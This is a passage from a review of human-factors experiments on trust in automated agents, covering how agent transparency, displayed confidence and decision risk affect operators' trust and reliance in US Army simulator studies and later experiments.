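A questionnaire that fails to predict behaviour can still detect that a new display has changed people's attitudes. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (Nesset, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) compared Malle and Ullman's measure with another questionnaire and a single question, using a scenario about COVID-19 triage. All three were equally sensitive to changes in trust.

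Answering 20 items after every mission would be tiresome, so researchers who measure trust that often may prefer a shorter questionnaire. Malle and Ullman accept that a single question may be enough if it specifies what the agent is trusted to do, and they have a ten-item version of their questionnaire for repeated use. Scharowski and colleagues are more critical of single questions and home-made questionnaires, which are common in AI research. Researchers usually build them without much quality control and often use them in only one study, which makes results hard to compare.

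Equal sensitivity to errors also doesn't prove that the questionnaires measure the same thing. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared Jian's checklist with Chancey and colleagues' 2017 scale in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, and found that they measure two different kinds of trust. An obvious error may lower every kind of trust. A transparent display could plausibly improve people's understanding of an agent without making them more confident in it, so two questionnaires with similar results for errors might give different results for transparency.

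Trust is also hard to measure in teams of people and agents, because surveys designed for people or for automation may miss what is specific to mixed teams. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examined trust surveys in this setting for this reason. A one-page corrigendum in the same volume is worth reading before using the paper's figures.

In *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Team Trust Metrics*, a US Army simulation study, crews operated a robotic ground vehicle from a command vehicle and engaged targets on a gunnery range. The study concluded that ratings of team performance and self-reports do not fully capture trust within a team. One reason may be that each crew member has several people and machines to trust. Someone who stops trusting the robot to find targets may rely more on the human gunner, so their answer to a single question about trust in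 the team could stay the same.

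## US Army simulator experiments on agent transparency

Much of the early evidence on agent transparency comes from simulator experiments by researchers connected with the US Army Research Laboratory. The experiments used three agents: a planner for a group of unmanned vehicles, a robotic mule that carries a squad's supplies, and a convoy manager called RoboLeader. In each experiment, the researchers varied how much people could see of the agent's reasons and predictions but left the agent unchanged. Any difference in trust between displays should therefore come from the displays.

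### The vehicle planner

In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, college students chose between a planner's first-choice and second-choice plan for each mission. Bhaskara describes the three displays they used. The basic display showed the recommended plan without reasons. The second added reasons, in a text box and a pie chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed, coverage and how well a vehicle suited the task. The fullest display also marked the planner's uncertainties. For example, a line of text might warn that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain, and a wedge or vehicle icon would become see-through.

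Each student completed a block of eight missions with each display. Before each mission, the student kept track of the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of which mattered for the choice. In every block, outside information of this kind made three of the planner's eight recommendations wrong.

When the planner gave its reasons, students could compare them with the messages. For instance, if the planner had chosen an aircraft for its speed, a student who had read that the commander wanted a quiet approach could tell that the planner had missed the order.

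The students made better use of the planner when they saw its reasons. They accepted 87 per cent of its right plans and rejected 67 per cent of its wrong ones, 11 and 12 percentage points more than with the basic display. When the display also showed uncertainty, they accepted 89 per cent of the right plans and rejected 81 per cent of the wrong ones.

Because five of every eight recommendations were right, overall accuracy is a weighted average:

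overall accuracy = (5 × proper use + 3 × correct rejection) ÷ 8

The same figures also give the share of all plans that the students accepted, right or wrong.

| Display | Proper use | Correct rejection | Overall accuracy | All plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68.1% | 64% |
| Reasons added | 87% | 67% | 79.5% | 67% |
| Reasons and uncertainty added | 89% | 81% | 86.0% | 63% |

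Someone who accepted every first-choice plan without reading anything would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time. With the basic display, the students beat this by less than six percentage points, or about half a mission in every eight. They rejected 55 per cent of the wrong recommendations, while tossing a coin to choose between the two plans would have rejected half. With the fullest display, they got nearly two more missions right in every eight than someone who accepted everything.

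The last column hardly changes because the students accepted about as many plans with the fuller displays as with the basic one. But they chose much better, and their acceptance of wrong plans fell from 45 per cent with the basic display to 19 per cent with the fullest one. Counting only how often they agreed with the planner would have missed this effect of transparency on reliance.

Showing uncertainty raised correct rejection by 14 points but hardly changed proper use. Bhaskara thinks the uncertainty information encouraged students to question the planner. However, they did not reject more of the right plans, as would be expected if they had simply become more suspicious. The information seems to have helped them tell good plans from bad ones, perhaps by directing their attention to the doubtful part of a plan.

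The effect on trust was less clear. The students rated their trust using the modified version of Jian's checklist, and Mercado and colleagues analysed the ratings for two of its four functions. Trust in how the planner analysed information did not differ between displays. The researchers had expected this because the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong.

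Trust in how the planner suggested decisions rose, but Bhaskara gives two accounts of which displays differed. In the detailed account, trust was higher with the fullest display than with the basic one, and the display with reasons alone did not differ from either. In the summary, trust differed significantly between the fullest display and the one with reasons alone. The detailed account is more plausible because it covers all three comparisons. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the research group's own 2018 review, reports only that this kind of trust increased with transparency. None of these accounts shows that reasons alone raised trust significantly above its level with the basic display.

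It is debatable whether this increase made trust better calibrated. The planner was right five times in eight with every display, so more trust was better calibrated only if the basic display had left trust too low. But the students may have had a good reason to feel more comfortable. With the fullest display, they caught about four in five of the planner's mistakes, so a bad recommendation was less likely to do harm. They may have reported this lower risk as trust in the planner.

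The experiment was also an easy test for transparency because the supporting information was accurate. A real planner might have the wrong fuel level for an aircraft and so display a convincing reason for a bad plan. An operator who checked the recommendation against that reason could become more confident in the mistake. Mercado and colleagues' results cannot show how often this would happen.

The students made better decisions without a measurable increase in workload, and they decided as quickly with the fullest display as with the basic one. They also rated both of the more informative displays as more usable. Mercado and colleagues contrasted these results with earlier research, in which better performance had come with higher workload and slower responses.

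### A replication with slower decisions

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with a redesigned interface. Students again made better decisions with more transparent displays, without reporting significantly more workload, but this time they took longer to respond.

Stowers and colleagues think the delay probably came from processing the additional information. The new layout may also have contributed. Mercado and colleagues had put much of the information into a pie chart and the vehicle icons on the map, while the new interface put most of it into text and a sliding scale in a separate area below. Students therefore had to read more and look away from the map to do so. An earlier target-classification experiment by Helldin and colleagues, which the 2018 review cites, also found that information about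 sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved performance but slowed decisions.

A small delay hardly matters to an operator with ten minutes to choose a route, but it could matter a lot if a vehicle is about to enter an ambush. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested whether the benefits of transparency would hold under time pressure.

Descriptions of the replication differ about what the students saw. According to the 2018 review, even the least transparent display included reasons, the second added predictions, and the third also added uncertainty. Stowers and colleagues describe a basic display with only a map and proposed routes, a second with reasons, and a third with reasons and uncertainty. If the review is right, the better decisions must have come from the predictions or uncertainty, because all the students saw reasons. If Stowers and colleagues are right, some or all of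 the improvement could have come from the reasons.

The replication also failed to reproduce the earlier result on trust, though its results on decisions were much closer to the original's. Mercado and colleagues had found that trust increased in the planner's decisions but not in its analysis of information. According to the 2018 review, the replication instead found an increase in trust in the planner's ability to analyse information. One reason may be that a questionnaire covering several functions is more likely to produce a significant result by chance.

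People also did not necessarily like the display that helped them most. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an earlier evaluation of the interface, usability appeared to fall when the screen showed uncertainty, even though performance improved and people relied more on key parts of the interface. Bhaskara notes that the published results lacked the statistics needed to tell whether the differences were significant. If the differences were real, a designer who chose the display users preferred could have picked the less effective one.

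### The robotic squad member

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robotic mule that travels with soldiers on foot. It selects its own actions, such as going around an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts how they will affect its resources. The soldiers do not approve these actions one by one, but they need to know what the mule is doing and why. Experiments with it therefore test whether people understand and trust an agent, and provide little evidence about whether they accept the right advice.

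In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three groups of 15. All watched the mule move across a map through six scenarios and answered questions about it along the way. The first group saw only the mule's current state, shown by four icons for its sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications. The icons turned from green to yellow or red as the mule's condition worsened.

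The second group also saw coloured zones on the map. A red zone might mean rough ground, enemy shelling or jammed communications, and a green zone might mean smooth ground, supporting fire or a clear signal. Boyce and colleagues called this reasoning information because the zones showed what could help or hinder the mule. The third group saw the zones plus icons that predicted the mule's condition at the end of the route. Fainter zones marked uncertain hazards and advantages.

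The students rated their trust before and after the scenarios on an 11-item version of Jian's checklist, with possible totals from 11 to 77:

| Information shown | Trust before | Trust after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 54.6 | 52.7 | −1.9 |
| Current state and zones | 57.2 | 60.7 | +3.5 |
| Current state, zones, predictions and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 | −1.4 |

Only the second group's trust rose, but the second and third groups ended up trusting the mule about equally, with scores within a point of each other. The third group had started more than four points higher, which accounts for most of the difference in how their trust changed, so the result is weak evidence that predictions and uncertainty cancelled the benefit of showing reasons.

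The statistics are also weak. The changes differed only just significantly across the three groups (p = 0.045), and no pair of groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. On a second trust questionnaire, also completed before and after, the changes did not differ significantly between groups. On a third, which the students completed only afterwards, both groups with zones had higher average scores than the group without them. Boyce and colleagues concluded that their sample was too small and that the experiment was best treated as a pilot.

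The most useful finding may be the students' answers when asked which parts of the display they had used or found useful. In the second group, 11 of the 15 named the zones. In the third group, which had the same zones, only three did, while 12 named the icons for the mule's current state. Nobody in the third group named the predictions or the marks for uncertainty. These students had the most information, but they seem to have relied mainly on the icons, which every group had.

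This finding makes it harder to conclude how predictions affect trust. If the third group largely ignored the predictions, the experiment tested the effect of a crowded screen more than the effect of predictions. Boyce and colleagues suggested presenting the predictions differently because the icons for the mule's current and future condition looked so similar.

Selkowitz and colleagues later tested a redesigned display, in experiments described by Bhaskara and the 2018 review. An icon showed the main reason for the mule's current action, such as saving time or resources. Red blocks showed how much of a resource the action would use, and faint blocks showed further use that was possible but not certain. For example, one solid block and one faint one meant that the mule would certainly use a little of a resource and might use a moderate amount.

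Each participant used four versions of this display, in an order that varied between participants. The simplest showed the mule's current state, and the other three successively added its motive, its predictions, and its uncertainty. Participants also had to watch the surroundings for threats. Whenever the mule met an obstacle, the simulation paused and they answered questions about what it was doing, why, and what would happen next.

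Trust was highest when the display included predictions but not uncertainty, and was significantly higher than with either of the two simpler displays. It was slightly lower when the display also showed uncertainty. Bhaskara's summary calls this a reduction, but the difference was not significant. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) more cautiously reports that trust did not increase further when the interface added uncertainty.

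Participants' understanding followed a similar pattern. They were better able to explain the mule's actions and foresee what would happen to it when the display included predictions than when it showed only the mule's state and motive. Perhaps people understand a motive better once they can see its expected result. The mule's choice of a longer path to save its battery makes more sense if the display also shows how much battery the shorter path would have used. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve understanding further, and workload was about the same for all four displays.

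These results seem to conflict with Mercado and colleagues' finding that people performed best, and trusted the planner's decisions most, when they saw uncertainty information. The tasks may explain the difference. Students using the planner had to accept or reject a plan, so a warning about a doubtful assumption could change their decision. Participants watching the mule had no plan to reject, and most of the questions they answered did not depend on the mule's level of uncertainty. Showing uncertainty may improve decisions without improving understanding much, or trust in an agent that people only watch.

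### RoboLeader's convoys

RoboLeader manages a convoy of the operator's own vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft. In earlier experiments it had reduced operators' workload, but they tended to go along with its mistakes when it had a high level of autonomy. Wright and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether operators would be less complacent if they could see its reasons.

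When the convoy came near a possible hazard, such as fog or heavy traffic, RoboLeader recommended a detour. The operator could accept the detour or stay on the original route. Messages from command reported whether the hazard was real or had already cleared, so an attentive operator could tell when the detour was unnecessary. RoboLeader was right 66 per cent of the time. Operators also had to answer command's questions and search several camera feeds for threats, which left them less attention for the route.

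In the first experiment, 60 people in three groups completed three missions each, and each group received one kind of message throughout. The first group learned only that RoboLeader recommended a detour. The second also learned the reason, such as dense fog. The third learned the reason and how old the information was, for example that the report of fog had come in an hour earlier.

People who saw only the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than either of the other groups. They did not reject more of the right ones, so they had not simply become more reluctant to follow RoboLeader. Adding the age of the report largely removed this benefit. People who saw both the reason and the age accepted somewhat fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw no reason, but the difference was not significant.

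RoboLeader showed operators the age of a report, which can be useful because fog reported an hour ago may have lifted, but it did not explain how to interpret that age. An hour might make a traffic report worthless but matter much less for a blocked bridge. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged complacency. If so, operators who could not decide what the extra detail meant left the decision to RoboLeader. Mercado and colleagues' uncertainty display was easier to use because it showed what was uncertain.

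Wright and colleagues predicted that reasons would raise trust and that adding the age of the report would lower it, but they found something close to the reverse. According to Bhaskara, the group that saw only reasons reported the lowest trust, slightly below the group with no reasons and significantly below the group that also saw the age of the report. The overall differences between the three groups were not significant, and the curved pattern was barely significant (p = 0.046).

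If the pattern is real, it is the clearest example in these experiments of transparency improving decisions without raising trust. RoboLeader was wrong about a third of the time, and the people who saw its reasons were best able to notice its errors. They trusted it least and followed its bad advice least often. The people who saw the age of the report trusted it most, but followed more of its bad advice. The extra detail may have made RoboLeader seem more thorough than it was.

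The wrong acceptances may not show complacency, because an operator can check a bad recommendation and still accept it. Wright and colleagues expected complacent operators to decide faster, but decision times in the first experiment did not differ between the groups. The researchers used recordings of operators' eye movements to estimate workload. The same recordings might have shown whether operators looked at the messages from command before accepting a detour.

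The improvement in overall decisions was also smaller than the fall in wrong acceptances suggests. When Wright and colleagues combined all correct decisions, acceptances and rejections, the group with reasons did only marginally better than the group without them and did not differ significantly from the group that saw the age of the report.

### When operators already know more

In the first RoboLeader experiment, the map showed hazards only on the original route, so operators knew nothing about the detour. In the second, the map showed hazards on both routes. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), the dissertation based on these experiments, reports that RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacency in the second experiment and did not improve trust. Operators may have used the reasons in the first experiment to make up for what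 they could not see, and needed them less once they could compare both routes on the map.

Showing people the age of the report again harmed their performance, and they decided more quickly. Wright's view that ambiguous details encourage complacency fits these quicker decisions better than it fits anything in the first experiment, because people who were struggling to interpret the detail should have taken longer.

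The second experiment also showed that the same display can affect people differently. Wright and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire that measures complacency potential, a person's general tendency toward complacency about automation. Without RoboLeader's reasons, high and low scorers accepted about as many wrong recommendations. When they saw the reasons, with or without the age of the report, low scorers did better than high scorers. The 2018 review suggests that the gap arose mainly because the reasons hurt the performance of people prone to complacency, rather than because they helped the others.

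That result is awkward for designers, who add reasons mainly to keep complacent operators alert. Perhaps people inclined to trust automation took any reason as a sign that RoboLeader had done its work, while more sceptical people compared the reason with the map. To solve this, an armed force would have to adjust the display to the operator or teach operators how to use the reasons.

Wright compared the two experiments and found that operators who knew more about their surroundings rejected more of RoboLeader's recommendations, whatever the display. They also reported less trust in RoboLeader when they saw either no reasons or the ambiguous detail. When they saw reasons alone, the additional information on the map did not affect their trust or complacency. So operators could become more sceptical of RoboLeader either by reading its reasons or by seeing the hazards for themselves, and doing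 both added little.

Predictions had mixed effects in another pair of route-planning experiments, which Wright and colleagues published in 2015 and Bhaskara reviewed. Participants chose routes for a team of simulated soldiers and tried to use as few resources as possible. In the second experiment, the team also had a robot that needed fuel and battery power. People who saw reasons used less fuel than people with the basic display. Adding a graph that predicted how each choice would affect the whole mission raised fuel use, but not to the level of the basic display. The displays did not significantly affect battery use or the team's other resources.

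### How far the experiments can be compared

It is tempting to line up these experiments by level and ask how much transparency is best. But researchers who used the same names for the levels often showed people quite different things:

| Experiment | What counted as reasoning | What the researchers added to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, planner | Why the planner preferred its plan, factor by factor | What the planner was unsure of |
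| Boyce and colleagues, mule | Coloured zones on the map | Predicted condition and uncertain zones, together |
| Selkowitz and colleagues, mule | The main motive for the current action | Predicted costs, then uncertainty |
| Wright and colleagues, RoboLeader | The hazard behind a recommended detour | The age of the report |

Boyce and colleagues' zones are the most doubtful example of showing an agent's reasoning. They showed what the ground was like but not how the mule weighed one hazard against another, so a student could have used them to understand the mule's difficulties without learning anything about how it made decisions. An icon showing the mule's motive comes closer to what Chen and colleagues meant by reasoning when they proposed the SAT model.

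The additions in the last column differ even more. One was an explicit warning that fog might slow a vehicle, which pointed operators to an assumption they should check and helped them reject bad plans. Another was an unexplained figure for the age of a report, which gave operators another problem to solve and seems to have stopped them from rejecting bad plans. An average across these experiments would combine the two, so it makes more sense to ask whether each piece of information helps the operator with the decision at hand.

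Each level also included everything in the level below it, so more transparency always meant more information on the screen. When results were worse with the fullest display, the cause could have been the content of the added information or the amount. Researchers could separate the two by showing one group uncertainty without reasons, or by adding irrelevant text of the same length, but these experiments included neither comparison.

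The experiments also differed in how many displays each person used. Mercado and colleagues and Selkowitz and colleagues had each person use every display, which cancels out differences between trusting and suspicious people. But someone who has just seen the planner's reasons may rate it less trustworthy on the next display simply because the reasons are gone. Boyce and colleagues and Wright and colleagues gave each person only one display, so participants had nothing to compare it with. However, chance differences between these small groups could look like effects of the display, as the uneven starting scores for the mule show.

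Most participants were students with no military training. Their average age was about 21 in both Boyce and colleagues' study and the first RoboLeader experiment. Boyce and colleagues' sessions lasted about two hours, including questionnaires and about 45 minutes of training. Both groups of researchers offered 15 dollars an hour, although some RoboLeader participants took course credit instead. Three people recruited for the first RoboLeader experiment fell asleep during it. Participants risked little more than embarrassment from a wrong route, so they were hardly vulnerable to the agent.

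Experienced soldiers would probably take the task more seriously, but transparency would not necessarily help them more. They would know more about terrain, vehicles and what a commander is likely to want, so they might resemble the participants in the second RoboLeader experiment, who could see both routes and gained little from RoboLeader's reasons. But a soldier with months of practice might learn what the age of a report means for each kind of hazard, and so find useful the information that confused the students.

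The agents were also much less reliable than an armed force would want. The planner was wrong in three missions out of eight, and RoboLeader about one time in three. People who see an agent fail that often have good reason to keep checking it, so the experiments may underestimate how complacent operators would become with a better one. The problem is hard to avoid in a short session. If the planner had been wrong only once in 50 missions, about 62 per cent of students (0.98 to the power of 24) would have finished all 24 missions without seeing a wrong plan, and Mercado and colleagues would have had almost no correct rejections to count.

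## Experiments that vary risk, confidence and outcome

In the Army experiments, researchers varied the display but not the stakes. They therefore could not test the 1995 model's prediction that an operator who trusts a planner equally on two missions will depend on it less on the mission where a mistake would have worse consequences.

### Higher stakes and paid checks

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) had participants choose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission with help from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. One group had a more transparent version of the aid than the other. Financial incentives made mistakes cost more on some missions than on others. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but using it carried a penalty.

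On high-risk missions, participants checked the aid's advice more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency led participants to check the advice less, but it did not make their decisions more accurate or change their workload. High risk slowed decisions only when the aid was less transparent.

Loft and colleagues measured accuracy, checking, decision time and workload, so their results concern reliance rather than trust. Participants relied less on the aid's advice when they had more to lose, roughly as the model predicts. However, the model's threshold rule covers only taking a risk or holding back, and the calculator gave participants a third option, which was to reduce the risk with a little extra effort.

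Checking can rise while trust stays the same. Suppose a participant thinks the aid is wrong one time in five, and a check costs 5 cents and always exposes an error. If a mistake costs 10 cents, accepting the advice unchecked loses 2 cents on average, so the check is not worth buying, but if a mistake costs a dollar, the average loss is 20 cents and the check is worth buying.

Loft and colleagues regard it as a benefit that people checked less when the display was more transparent, since this saved time and effort. This is reasonable if the display already showed what people would have learned from the calculator. But people caught more of the aid's errors when the stakes were higher, not when the display was more transparent.

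Tatasciore and colleagues did not find the effect of stakes again when they used the same kind of incentive in 2025. In the first of their two experiments, 73 students completed 150 missions, each labelled as low or high risk, and lost more of their bonus for mistakes on the high-risk ones. The label made no significant difference to how often they accepted correct advice or rejected incorrect advice, or to how long they took.

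The researchers doubt that the students perceived too little risk, because the instructions were clear and the method had worked before. But the 1995 model concerns risk as the trustor perceives it, and clear instructions do not guarantee that the students cared about the difference in risk. The results may also conflict because Loft and colleagues' participants had a calculator, which gave them something definite to do about a risky decision, while these students could only study the screen more carefully.

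### Interfering with a teammate

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report for the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which larger potential losses changed behaviour. Thirty people each received 50 dollars, then spent seven minutes defending a no-fly zone from enemy targets. Each participant controlled four aircraft in one area, and an autonomous teammate controlled four in another. Participants in one group could lose 10 dollars if they scored too low, and those in the other could lose 40.

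They could cross into the teammate's area and destroy targets there, but the scoring discouraged unnecessary help. A participant gained 50 points if the teammate destroyed a red target in its own area, gained 30 for doing the job personally, and lost 30 if the target got through. If *q* is the chance that the teammate succeeds, and the participant would certainly succeed, leaving the target to the teammate earns more points on average when

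50*q* − 30(1 − *q*) > 30, so *q* > 3/4.

The less valuable orange targets give the same threshold. The calculation does not include the money, so a participant who wanted only to reach the required score had the same best strategy whether failure cost 10 or 40 dollars. The larger sum might still have been a reason to try harder.

The group with 40 dollars at stake nevertheless intervened more often. Fewer enemies reached the no-fly zone, but the group did not score significantly higher, perhaps because it lost 20 points for each unnecessary intervention against a red target. Shaw concludes that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high and add to their own workload for no gain.

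Shaw treats frequent intervention as a sign of low trust, but intervention measures reliance. The two groups could have trusted the teammate equally, with one intervening more only because it had more to lose.

### Trust ratings under risk

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) measured both trust and reliance. Forty drivers watched online videos in a simulated car that could steer and keep its speed on a motorway. The first drive was in sunshine. The second was in heavy rain with poor visibility, and the researchers told drivers that half of their pay depended on how well they drove. The drivers rated their current trust in the system eight times during each drive. On the riskier drive, they trusted the car less, watched the road more and took over the controls more often.

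These results seem to fit the model, but the car also swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times during the riskier drive. A swerve is evidence about the automation's ability, which is separate from perceived risk in the model. The drivers may have trusted the car less because it drove worse. All of them also did the low-risk drive first, so the order could explain some of the difference.

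Under a strict reading of the 1995 model, higher stakes should reduce reliance but not trust. Yet trust ratings also fell with risk in *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, where people imagined journeys in a self-driving car and trusted it less on a fast expressway than on slow local roads. Perhaps people rating their trust in a car consider both how well it drives and what could happen to them if it failed. If so, trust ratings collected under different stakes would partly reflect perceived risk.

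### Why displayed confidence did not help

An agent can also show operators when a particular recommendation is doubtful. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students complete 200 vehicle missions, half with a basic display and half with a more transparent one that included bar charts of the program's calculations. If the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the chart. The program was right on 75 per cent of missions.

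For about half of the students, the program also reported its confidence in each recommendation. These students learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. These figures were accurate, and each label appeared on half of the missions.

The researchers measured both trust and reliance. Students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who didn't, and the two groups did not differ significantly in decision time, workload or trust. But the labels did affect students' decisions. When the program was only somewhat confident, students who saw the labels accepted fewer of its right recommendations and rejected more of its wrong ones than when it was highly confident. They also took longer to reach a correct decision, about 12.0 seconds compared with 10.3.

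The last two columns of this table follow from the published percentages and the number of right and wrong recommendations with each label:

| Display and label | Proper use | Correct rejection | Correct decisions per 50 missions | If students had accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, somewhat confident | 85% | 74% | 40 | 30 |
| Basic, highly confident | 89% | 62% | 43 | 45 |
| More transparent, somewhat confident | 89% | 75% | 42 | 30 |
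| More transparent, highly confident | 93% | 67% | 45 | 45 |

Lower confidence from the program made students more sceptical of all its advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. With each display, they rejected more wrong plans but also more right ones. When the program was highly confident, the students' own judgement did not improve the results, and with the basic display they would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation.

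A label of 60 per cent is also not enough reason on its own to reject advice, because the advice is still more likely to be right than wrong. The label can help only by changing how much weight students give to what they have found out for themselves. Even with perfect weighting, students who could tell right advice from wrong as well as these did with the basic display could have gained only about two correct decisions per 100 missions from the labels. This estimate relies on the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, which treats people's ability to distinguish right advice from wrong separately from their general readiness to accept it.

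Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence were less likely to follow its bad advice about ice on the aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by always disagreeing with it, and some reported doing so.

The researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt students to check the bar charts for the error, but the labels changed behaviour in much the same way with both displays. Unlike Mercado and colleagues' uncertainty display, these labels did not indicate where to look. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, an experiment with a similar task, participants whose trust was inappropriate saw a general message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully, but their decisions were no more accurate.

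Students' trust in the program was low, averaging 2.29 on a scale from 1 to 5 with the basic display and no labels, and 2.58 with the more transparent display. Yet they accepted about 71 and 75 per cent of its recommendations, respectively. They could rely on a program they did not much trust because it was right more often than not and mistakes had little consequence for them. Students rated their trust at the end of each block of 100 missions, so the ratings could not show whether trust rose and fell with the labels.

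### Letting operators choose the display

If operators ignore information that appears automatically, they might pay more attention to information they have asked for. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea in both of their 2025 experiments by letting students choose for each mission whether to see the more transparent display. The display added no waiting time and little clutter to the screen.

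Students chose the transparent display on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, which had 88 participants. In the second experiment, nearly a quarter of students never chose it, and about one in seven chose it every time. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than either fixed display did. In the second experiment, students trusted the program more when they had the choice than when they had only the basic display, but not more than when they always had the transparent one. In the first experiment, trust did not differ, and workload was higher when students had the choice.

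In the first experiment, students tended to choose the transparent display, which gave more information, on missions that looked difficult. They rated the difficulty of these missions at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for missions on which they kept the basic display. But they chose the transparent display almost equally often on low-risk and high-risk missions (37 and 40 per cent). They seem to have considered how likely a mistake was but not how serious it would be, although both matter when deciding whether a check is worth the effort.

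It is hard to tell whether the students asked for too little information. They asked mainly on hard missions, so comparing their accuracy with and without the information would make the display look less useful than it was. Researchers could solve this by granting a random half of the requests and comparing the students' decisions after granted and refused requests.

### A robot that changes the plan

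In the 1995 model, outcomes also affect how the trustor later judges the other party. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) compared the effect of an outcome with that of an explanation. Eighty-two people, mostly university students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission to collect supplies from a helicopter. In training, the robot led them over a bridge. In the actual mission, it suddenly left the planned route.

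The robot told half of the participants that the river had dried up, which opened a faster route. With the others, it turned without saying anything. At the riverbank, some participants read that they had crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early. The rest read that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed.

Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 7 at four points in the mission. Kox and colleagues call the combined score trust, but it measures perceived trustworthiness. They could not measure reliance, because participants had to stay close to the robot whatever they thought of it.

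The explanation made the most difference right after the robot's surprising turn. Ratings of the silent robot fell, while ratings of the robot that explained itself held steady, leaving a gap of 1.2 points. By the end of the mission, this gap had shrunk to 0.8 points, half the 1.6-point gap between success and failure. The robot that explained itself but failed finished with about the same rating as the silent robot that succeeded, and the difference was not significant.

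Kox and colleagues expected an explanation to reduce the effect of failure on the robot's ratings, but a good or bad outcome changed ratings by about as much whether or not the robot had explained itself. One reason may be that the robot's explanation in the failed mission was wrong, since the riverbed had not fully dried out. Ratings might fall less for a robot that gave a correct reason and then failed through bad luck.

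The results fit the model's feedback loop fairly well. The outcome changed ability ratings more than integrity ratings, as one would expect after a mistake about a river. The benevolence results are harder to interpret, because participants in the successful and failed missions rated it differently before they knew the outcome.

The results are less reassuring for calibration, because the explanation protected the robot's reputation equally well whether the robot was about to save two minutes or ruin the mission. Participants could not see the river when the robot turned, so they could not check the reason it gave. The outcome was better evidence, but it was only one event, and a sensible decision can turn out badly.

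In a third drive, Ebinger and colleagues had the automated car swerve strongly into the next lane twice for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Drivers' trust dropped at once and then gradually recovered in full, and the timing of the failures made no difference. Drivers watched the road more as soon as a failure began and went back to watching it less as soon as it ended, while their trust was still recovering. Trust alone cannot explain this pattern. The drivers seem to have been responding to the immediate danger, which is closer to perceived risk.

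### How much participants had to lose

When every decision has the same stakes, researchers cannot tell whether an operator accepts a planner's plans out of trust or because mistakes do not matter. In 2017, Chancey and colleagues addressed this by telling some participants that poor performance would keep them in the experiment longer without extra pay. Trust helped to explain how far these participants complied with the automation, but not how far the others did. Laboratory participants usually have nothing at stake, which may be one reason why trust questionnaires often predict their behaviour poorly.

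Varying the risk also shows whether a display helps with high-risk decisions, where help matters most. Loft and colleagues found that transparency removed the delay on high-risk decisions, which they could detect only because they had included low-risk decisions for comparison.

None of these experiments involved much real risk. Tatasciore and colleagues paid a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars for 150 missions, or at most 20 cents a mission on average. Shaw's participants could lose up to 40 of the 50 dollars the researchers had just given them, so even the worst performers kept 10 dollars. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study thought half of their pay was at risk, although everyone received the full amount. Kox and colleagues used no rewards or losses, only a story in which other troops would run out of supplies.

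Experiments with small stakes can show the direction of an effect, as they did for checking and intervention, but not its size when lives are at risk. A pilot in real danger might check every recommendation, or might have no time to check any. The amount of money at stake also doesn't show how much risk participants felt. To measure that, researchers would have to ask them how bad a mistake would be and how likely the task was to go wrong, separately from how much they trusted the agent.

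## Experiments with AI advice and AI assistants

The people in the simulator experiments were trained for their task and could check the agent against maps, messages or charts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug or a tax rule usually has no relevant training and no other source at hand, and the chatbot writes both the answer and the reasons for it. Experiments with ordinary users therefore test whether transparency still helps people who have few other ways to judge an answer.

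### Machine-learning advice before chatbots

In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course who graded each other's work, with an algorithm correcting for harsh and lenient markers. Students whose grade was lower than they expected trusted the process less, unless they had read a short explanation of the correction. Also showing students the individual marks and the calculation removed the explanation's benefit.

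In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its workings were either visible or hidden. People who saw the simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not make better use of its advice. When a model badly misjudged an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were worse at correcting the mistake, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them.

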